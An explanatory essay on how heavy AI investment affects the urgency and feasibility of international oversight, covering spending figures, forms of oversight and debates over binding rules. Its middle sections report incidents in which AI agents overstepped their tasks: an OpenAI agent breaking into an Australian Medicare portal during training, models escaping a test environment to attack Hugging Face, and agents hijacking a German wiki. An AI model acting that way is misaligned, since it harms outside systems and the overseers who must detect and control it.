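# How large investment in AI development affects the feasibility and urgency of international oversight

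## What is being spent, and what international oversight would mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on very large numbers of specialised chips housed in data centres. The biggest data centres draw as much power as several hundred thousand homes. A small group of companies, most of them American, now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, buildings and power supply. Governments, scientists and some company executives are debating whether states should jointly monitor or limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The spending may make international rules both more necessary and harder to agree on.

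Most published figures measure capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. They usually cover the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest cloud data centres. The asset manager Vanguard puts hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $97 billion in 2020, $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. It gives an analysts' consensus of about $1.1 trillion for 2027, then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. The nearly flat forecast after 2027 probably reflects uncertainty about those years more than companies' plans.

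### What the totals count

The 2026 figure still rests partly on forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of company results, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their spending since January to just over $515 billion. As of late October, their combined guidance for the full year was $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. To meet it, they must spend more than $200 billion again in the final quarter.

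Totals for the same year differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because analysts count different firms. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The rating agency Moody's counts six American firms (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026), and Morgan Stanley counts eight (reported in Insider Monkey, *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*, 2026). The bank Jefferies gives a consensus forecast for four firms (reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). For China, the research firm Rhodium Group adds up the AI infrastructure of 13 listed companies (reported in Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026).

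| Firms counted | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | $1.04 trillion | Fitzgerald for 2026; Jefferies, in 金融界, for 2027 |
| The same four and SpaceX | up to $828 billion | | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Six American hyperscalers | over $785 billion | up to about $1 trillion | Moody's, in Caixin Global |
| Hyperscalers as a group | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion | Vanguard |
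| Eight large companies | | about $1.6 trillion | Morgan Stanley, in Insider Monkey |
| 13 listed Chinese companies | $139 billion | over $193 billion | Rhodium, in Stan |

None of the American company totals measures only AI spending. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. The rest went to other parts of the company, which also runs warehouses. SpaceX's total also covers a rocket business. The totals also miss some AI spending. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's fifth would appear in its reported capital expenditure. Moody's counts about $1.2 trillion in data-centre leases among the six American firms, over $820 billion of it for leases that have not yet begun.

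What the money buys also matters for oversight. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it depreciates over around six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years.

Training a single model costs much less than hyperscalers spend in total. A training run occupies chips for weeks or months, so its capital cost depends on how much of their working life it uses up. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives a capital cost of $25–30 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, a size it describes as a baseline for training the next generation of models. If a run occupies the whole site for three months, the site's costs divide as Alphabet's do, and the buildings last 20 years, the run uses up roughly $0.8–0.9 billion of capital, around a thousandth of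 what hyperscalers are spending in 2026. This estimate excludes electricity, staff and the failed experiments that come before a final run, and it relies on one company's proportions from one quarter.

Some developers cannot afford even that. Stan quotes the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Much of the remaining capital pays for inference, the running of finished models for users. S&P Global expects inference to be the main use of AI data centres by the end of the decade. A rule that applied only to training would therefore not cover a large and growing part of the investment.

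In the first quarter of 2026, investors put $255.5 billion of venture funding (money for young companies) into AI companies worldwide, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. About two thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Adding this to the hyperscalers' total would count some dollars twice, because AI developers spend much of what they raise on renting computing power, and the hyperscalers build data centres to rent to them.

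The best-known series, Stanford University's AI Index, is also easy to misread. It put corporate investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, which is close to Vanguard's $241 billion for the same year only by coincidence. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) treat the AI Index total as a broad signal of where capital is going and warn against reading it as a measure of new productive capital. The total includes company acquisitions, which transfer money without building new data centres.

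State funding is the hardest to isolate, especially in China. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four sources of money for AI-related technology there: companies, the government budget, the state-dominated banking system, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. Only the budget is clearly public money, but the state is also involved in at least two of the other sources. Reports in June 2026 that China planned to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years caused some excitement abroad. The research firm Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had announced the figure 18 months earlier, as a projection of the total investment their guidelines would generate. That total is about $60 billion a year, which Trivium called "peanuts" compared with American hyperscalers' spending.

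### Where the money is

Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level. An older Rhodium estimate, which the Bank of Finland's research institute cites in BOFIT (2026), was that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025. Differences in growth do not explain the gap between these estimates. Rhodium expects Chinese spending to rise 103% in 2026, and Vanguard's figures put the American rise at about 87%, which would narrow the ratio only from ten to about nine. The estimates must cover different things, so it is safer to say only that the United States outspends China several times over.

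The gap between the United States and China is narrower in physical terms. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Caixin Global. The agency expects 100 and 67 by 2030. These figures include many data centres that have little to do with AI, and they don't measure the quality of the chips inside. But land and construction cost less in China, so China looks further behind when compared in dollars than in buildings.

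Chinese companies' latest results suggest that their spending will peak fairly soon. In the quarter they reported in November 2026, Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), down from 67.7 billion the quarter before, and Tencent spent 63.6 billion yuan, up 257% from a year earlier. 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) reports that both companies told analysts they expect spending to fall after 2028, partly because they expect Chinese-made chips to be plentiful by then. Stan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

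Gulf money is easy to miss in totals of this sort because state funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and those purchases count as funding for American companies. Abu Dhabi also agreed in 2025 to host a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. If completed, the campus would cost $125–150 billion at S&P Global's price per gigawatt.

Europe is a long way behind in AI investment. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. These figures date from early 2025 and are now far too low, but later company results give no sign that Europe has caught up.

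Spending is even more concentrated by company than by country. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for roughly nine tenths of the spending Moody's expects from the six American hyperscalers. An agreement that included those four companies, a handful of AI developers and perhaps a dozen Chinese firms would cover most of the capital now going into frontier AI.

It is uncertain whether the spending can keep rising. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. The combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders fell by 70%. Jefferies noted in November that investors were demanding higher returns to hold the companies' debt, and its strategist Christopher Wood thought the race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. But Amazon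 and Alphabet have both told investors to expect markedly higher spending in 2027, and Microsoft reports more demand than it can supply. The forecasts for 2027 are probably reasonable, but an argument about oversight is less well supported if it needs the growth of 2024–2026 to continue for another five years.

### Why states might act together

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Investment in AI creates both. According to a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), AI creates far more value for society than its makers can charge for, so private firms invest too little in it. As an example of a possible harm, Kerry and colleagues describe AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. This AI helps chemists find drugs, but it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. The victims of such a weapon might live in a country with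 no AI industry.

Within one country, a government can tax or regulate a company that causes harm. No government has that authority over the whole world, which leads to a collective-action problem. Each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back.

In a hypothetical example, five countries are each considering a risky AI programme. Each programme would give its owner a benefit of 10 and cause an expected harm of 4 to each of the five countries, including the owner. A government that counts only the effects on its own country values its programme at 10 − 4 = 6, so it goes ahead. Across all five countries, the programme is worth 10 − 20 = −10. If all five governments reason this way, each country ends up with 10 − (5 × 4) = −10, whereas each would have had 0 if all had refrained. A country that refrains alone ends up even worse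 off, at −16, because it still bears the harm from the other four programmes.

A promise by all five to refrain would fix this if each could trust the others to keep it. Real payoffs may differ. If the harm to the owner alone were greater than the benefit, each country would refrain without a treaty, and if the harms were small, no country would want one.

### Forms of international oversight

International oversight, broadly defined, is any arrangement by which states jointly monitor or limit AI development. These arrangements differ greatly in how much they require of those states.

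Shared science is the least demanding form of international oversight. Governments pool their experts' assessments of what AI can do and where the dangers lie, but remain free to ignore them. Both the UN and the British government have already convened panels to do this. Incident reporting requires a little more. States, or companies through them, tell one another when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it, much as airlines report near misses. This means giving up some secrecy and accepting some embarrassment. Under common testing, governments agree on a set of tests and let recognised bodies run them on new models. A network of national safety institutes, which grew out of a conference the British government held at Bletchley, is an early version. Testers need access to the models, but a bad result need not stop a release.

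Under licensing, a developer needs permission, which can be refused, before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability or size. Size usually means compute, the computing power that goes into a model, measured in arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the amount above which a licence is required. In an international version, each state would issue its own licences to a common standard.

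Inspected limits cap, for example, the compute in one training run or the number of chips in one building. No licence can permit more, and outside inspectors check that states comply. This checking, by whatever means, is called verification. A verified pause is stricter because everyone stops training above a certain level for a time, and every party gets enough access to satisfy itself that the others have stopped too. Limits can leave most business unchanged, whereas a pause halts the part of the work that investors value most, and a single party that secretly kept training could gain a great deal.

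Unlike a voluntary pledge, a binding agreement creates legal duties for states, but either can be strict or lenient. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it deals mainly with human rights and the rule of law and sets no limit on training runs. Two rivals could in principle observe a strict pause without a treaty, as long as each could see that the other was complying.

People have long disagreed about how far up this scale to aim. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three of OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues think this is premature. They argue that AI changes too fast for one central institution and that cooperation between the United States and China will stay narrow. They prefer many overlapping networks of governments, standards bodies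 and experts, modeled on the internet, where no single body is in charge. Their case is good for shared science, testing and standards, where duplication does little harm and one forum can succeed where another fails. It is weaker for limits on training, because a country that accepts a ceiling gives up something it wants, whereas everyone who connects to the internet gains by following the same protocols. Having several forums does not make a country more willing to accept that loss. Kerry and colleagues concede that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless Washington and Beijing agree first. Given where the capital is, the same probably holds for any limit on frontier training.

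### Urgency and feasibility

The urgency of international oversight is easy to confuse with its feasibility. Urgency is how much less an agreement would achieve if states made it in, say, three years instead of now. Feasibility is whether states would join, comply, and be able to check on one another. An agreement can be urgent but infeasible, as many people think a climate change treaty was for decades, or feasible but not worth the trouble.

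Feasibility and urgency can affect each other. If every year of delay makes an agreement harder to reach, governments have more reason to act soon. A crisis that makes the danger obvious may also make an agreement more feasible by persuading governments to negotiate when they would not have before.

Spending could act on urgency and feasibility in at least five ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

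Heavy investment affects oversight most directly by speeding up AI progress. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, so heavier spending should bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave governments less time. That makes oversight more urgent, though by less than the headline totals suggest, because much of the capital goes to serving customers.

The large returns expected from AI mainly affect the feasibility of international oversight. Amazon's management told investors in October that its cloud division could reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. A government that believes forecasts like this about its own companies has more to lose by accepting limits and more reason to suspect its rivals will cheat.

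Firms that spend on this scale can also lobby against rules, and policymakers have reason to listen to them when the economy relies on their investment.

By contrast, the physical visibility of large AI sites makes oversight more feasible. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much power as 750,000 American homes. It needs a grid connection, cooling and tens of billions of dollars of equipment, all of which leave traces that outsiders can look for. If frontier AI continues to need such sites, inspectors will have physical locations to visit and a short list of owners to question. But they cannot tell from the building alone whether the chips inside are training a prohibited model or answering users' everyday questions.

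Each new contract makes it more expensive to stop AI development. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), and some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. Not all of this spending is for AI. Meta's commitments include consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, according to an earlier count in 金融界's *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026). But the companies have promised most of the money to builders, landlords, chip suppliers and power companies, who would expect payment even if a treaty left the data centres idle.

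## The view that heavy spending makes binding rules urgent

Some people think heavy spending on AI means states should agree on binding rules soon. They argue that it brings more capable AI sooner, and that companies competing for very large returns have a reason to cut safety work that would slow them down. The resulting harms can fall on people in other countries, whose governments have little power over the developer, so national rules leave gaps. Each year of building also adds chips, contracts and users that a later agreement would have to deal with.

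The people who make this case don't all accept every step, and they ask for very different things.

### Who makes the case

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, fears that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cause human extinction. In February 2026 he testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said people used to think nobody could regulate AI because anyone could build it on a laptop in a garage. Now, he said, it costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and requires extremely specialised hardware, and this is the main point where international regulation could intervene. He mentioned tracking the location of chips and letting them run only approved types of AI, but he thought it would be more robust to stop making the chips altogether, and to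 stop building and maintaining the factories that produce them. In his view, the world has "potentially a few years", which is too little time to look for a perfect solution.

Much of Krueger's testimony is about whether oversight is feasible. He argues that governments can find AI development when it is expensive. His case for urgency relies on a forecast that superintelligence is a few years away. Heavy investment only weakly supports that forecast, because investors can pay a great deal for something that arrives late or never.

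Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a milder version of the view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked other organisations' computers. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally badly behaved but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

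Neither reason is directly about how much companies spend, but spending matters to the first because AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments. Better algorithms also account for much of AI's progress. One signatory of an open letter on the subject commented that people have learned to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". In Amodei's essay, however, money mainly makes existing dangers worse, through "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he was blunter in January, when he wrote that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that this makes it "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it". That statement could also be used to argue that binding rules are hopeless.

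Amodei asks for much less than Krueger's halt. Training would continue, but outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He has since turned these proposals into principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

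Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. This is some evidence for the premise about competition, though it may also look like hypocrisy. If a company whose head believes that speed is dangerous does not slow down alone, companies with less worried leaders probably won't either.

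The broadest support comes from employees. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies that build frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number later reached 1,386. The signatories warn that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development.

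The signatories of this letter ask for neither binding rules nor an immediate slowdown, and they don't mention investment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. A rough count from the first day, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, though senior researchers signed in greater proportion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger.

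Still, the letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the collective-action problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause. But a company gives up very little by endorsing a future mechanism. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

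### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The case is a useful test of the argument because the developer and the victim were in different countries. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

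The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), this happened during the training of a model for internal use only, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

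OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff did not pick it up for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute, so the government was partly responsible for the delay.

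Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He called the delay in reporting the breach "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

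Heavy spending probably contributed to the breach by paying for the compute needed for billions of runs, a scale at which rare failures happen often. A failure that happens once in every hundred million runs will happen about ten times in a billion, and someone then has to find those failures. But nothing in the published timeline connects the missing safeguards to investors, cost-cutting or a deadline. A developer with a much smaller budget could also have run an agent without safeguards.

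The breach is better evidence that harms cross borders. OpenAI was not selling this model, so an Australian law on AI products might not have covered it. Laws against unauthorised access to computers may apply, and an Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law and whether the law is adequate. Even if the taskforce finds an offence, Australian officials had no way to see the training, which took place inside a foreign company.

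The attack that Amodei cites came a month later. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's testing. This is strong evidence that a leading developer temporarily lost control of its agents, but weaker evidence for international rules, since Hugging Face is based in the United States. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the attack, about seven weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach in its own systems.

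Nolan (2026) describes another cross-border case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The Australian and German cases both point to a lack of prompt reporting. A legal duty to report could fix this regardless of how much companies were spending.

### What public bodies can afford

Governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, but have given them very little money by the industry's standards. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 is about 6,000 times as large. In 2024 the Canadian government set aside C$50 million over five years for a similar institute, or roughly US$7 million a year. These were founding budgets and later ones may be bigger, but even if the British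 figure grew tenfold, the companies would still be spending hundreds of times as much.

The ratio exaggerates the problem because inspectors do not need their own data centres, so pay is a fairer comparison. Krueger (2026) told the Canadian committee that companies have far more talent than government partly because investment lets them offer much higher salaries. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that rate, Canada's annual sum would employ about 18 people and leave no money for computers.

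Karpf thinks high pay at AI companies would undermine the outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside them. In Karpf's view, evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company or its investors pay them competitive salaries instead, they are no longer independent. Bank supervisors can do similar work, Karpf argues, because governments require banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

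Low government pay is a good reason to build up public expertise soon, since salaries will probably keep rising with investment. A large state could easily afford to pay more, as employing 500 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Competition for returns can work for safety as well as against it. Investment pays for safety research. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI's risks, and he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Researchers could not study those models if nobody had paid to build them. Customers also dislike AI that embarrasses them, so a company may earn more by making its products safer.

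*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how far this goes. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. When that happens, the agencies lose reputation or are fined. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then adds safety training of its own and finally decides how much to produce. The provider and the firms all try to maximise profit.

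Let N be the total amount of useful safety training behind one firm's product, counting both its own and the provider's. Tsoy assumes that accidents become rarer as N grows, but with diminishing returns, so that they reduce the firm's profit by *Ab*/*N*^β. Here *b* is how costly accidents are, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly training helps. If each unit of training costs λ, a firm that trains at all will continue until the last unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens at

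$$N = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

For example, suppose β and λ are both 1 and *bA* is 10,000. The firm then wants 100 units. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 40, the firm adds 60. If a government quadruples the cost of accidents by raising fines, the firm wants 200.

Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a safer firm gains partly by taking business from its rivals. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and β still at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply about 50% more safety training than the industry would choose collectively. But more competition does not always bring more safety, because additional rivals also reduce each firm's profits and therefore how much it has reason to spend on safety.

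The provider may do too little training, because bargaining lets the firms keep part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and the value of its training to the firms grows only with the square root of the amount. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, the provider does about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference at their own expense, so their products are no less safe but cost more to make safe.

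Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard increases investment when it requires more safety than the market would supply, although a very strict standard could drive the provider out of business. This result assumes perfect enforcement.

The model gives good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety, at least for ordinary accidents that customers notice and blame on the seller. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive out the others. The main version also has only one provider, so it leaves out the race between developers that worries Amodei and the letter's signatories. In the Medicare case, no customer was paying OpenAI for the agent, so nobody could bargain for a safer one, and the victim had no part in any sale. OpenAI's reputation could suffer only once outsiders found out.

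### Urgent for one country or for all

International regulation may not be urgent, even if regulation in general is. American companies do most of the spending, so the US government could act alone. It could require companies to put safeguards on models they use internally and to promptly notify anyone whose systems an agent enters, including foreign governments. Those two rules would have applied to the Australian, German and Hugging Face incidents. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

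The case for international rules depends on whether Washington would restrain its own companies, and whether that would be enough. A government has less reason to do so when much of the harm falls abroad, as in the example of the five countries. It may also fear that a rival will catch up. One signatory commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would start with domestic rules that make training and the internal use of models more transparent. But he thinks that transparency alone will not end an international race. He also thinks governments should start building the means to verify an agreement now, because many experts think an explosive acceleration of AI is plausible within two years.

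How long states can safely wait depends mostly on forecasts like these. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, an agreement reached in three years would come too late to prevent the attack he describes, and a national law passed next year might too. If such capabilities are a decade away, governments could pass national laws and learn from them before negotiating limits on training. The incidents of 2026 cannot show which forecast is right, because the agents did little damage and nobody knows how quickly their successors will improve. An international duty to report such incidents would be worth having under either forecast, and states could accept it without first agreeing on how close the danger is, because it would not require anyone to stop training.

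## The view that heavy spending puts binding rules out of reach

Others conclude from the same spending that states will not accept any binding limits on AI. They think a leading country has too much to gain from AI to give it up, and that its rival will continue regardless. Governments have also tied economic growth and military strength to the investment. If nobody can check who is complying, a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep it. Some who hold this view welcome the conclusion, while others regret it.

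### The prize, the rival and the problem of cheating

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, set out the case in detail for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. They think the United States and China are competing for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work) or superintelligence, either of which would give the winner a strategic advantage its rival could not match. A government that believes this sees coming second as a threat to its existence, so even $777 billion a year looks cheap.

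President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, disputes that the two countries are in the same race, and treats the desperate contest for superintelligence as a story told by American technology leaders and their supporters in government. If Kulacki is right, China would give up less by accepting a limit on superintelligence than Washington assumes, and a deal might be easier than it looks. But governments act on what they believe about their rivals, so the argument that binding rules are out of reach can hold even if the belief in a shared race is wrong.

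Spending strengthens that belief. American hyperscalers disclose their plans for 2027 in their quarterly results, and Chinese spending is forecast to double in 2026, so officials in each country see no sign that the other is preparing to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues note that people often answer calls for a slowdown or moratorium by pointing to the race.

Governments have also made AI part of their plans for growth and defence. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, one expert describes AI as an economic engine and a pillar of national security for the United States, and as geopolitical infrastructure for China. In May 2026 the US Department of War agreed with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A cap on frontier training would now also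 limit what those companies can offer the armed forces.

Many countries outside the race want the investment too, so they push less for rules than might be expected. Wilkinson and colleagues say the British government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American money. Many poorer countries care more about getting chips and models than about restraining the companies that make them. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that Washington will be suspicious of any middle power that follows a Chinese-led process, and that such a country could lose access to American compute and models. He therefore expects any Chinese-led effort to fail unless the United States backs it equally strongly.

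That leaves the problem of cheating. Suppose a country gains *G* if it secretly breaks a limit and gets away with it, and loses *L* if the others catch it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating pays on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

When the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the expected returns from AI make the gain nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than nine in ten. A larger gain therefore requires better inspection, which the two main powers have strong reasons to refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Leicht thinks the political costs of making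 rules verifiable are currently unacceptable to both powers.

This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on trust. It is less convincing as an argument against all treaties, because states could also agree on heavier penalties, or on checks that reveal violations without exposing the models. The conclusion depends on how well such checks would work, which cannot be judged from the size of the investment.

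### Unwilling or unable

The Trump administration mostly argues that binding rules are undesirable. Its June 2026 executive order lets companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. That month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

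Since American companies do most of the spending, the US government's refusal to accept global limits is enough to put them out of reach for now. But a new president or a change of mind could reverse that policy. The government is also willing to hold AI back when it sees a reason to. Brookings reports that after it put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, some US partners wanted reassurance about access to American models. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate the industry at home.

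Wilkinson and colleagues regret the deadlock. They consider binding coordination on many aspects of AI nearly impossible, but they allow for limited agreements in narrow areas. They argue that better-designed summits will not help because the parties want different things. They think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a loss of control over a powerful system. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them.

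Their leading example is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, after which states agreed to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. They also examine the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced new international rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning that a crisis can also produce a disjointed response. They argue that crises lead to better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place, and that the opportunity passes as attention shifts. So they want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building back-channels like the Cold War "red phones".

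The examples support the claim that crises can help, but they can't show that crises are necessary, because all of them involve a crisis. The Antarctic Treaty is evidence that they aren't. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, without a disaster to prompt them, to keep Antarctica free of military activity and to let each other inspect their bases. But few people expected to make much money in Antarctica, so the case also fits the view that large potential gains hinder agreement.

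Chernobyl is also a mixed precedent. Five months after the accident, states adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Neither limited how many reactors a country could build. After an AI crisis, governments might similarly accept a duty to report incidents quite quickly but still refuse a limit on training.

### Summits and the United Nations

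The AI summits of 2025 and 2026 fit the pessimistic view fairly well. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley in 2023, was about safety. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers had renamed it the AI Action Summit. China and dozens of other countries signed a declaration there, but the United States and Britain declined to, even though it was not binding.

India hosted the next summit early in 2026. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that works on human rights and technology, complained of the host's "visible cosiness" to AI companies as it pursued investment and competitiveness. The group's staff left wondering where meaningful progress on safe AI could realistically happen next. They also blamed the event's structure, which covered almost every AI topic and so made it hard to build a coalition around any of them.

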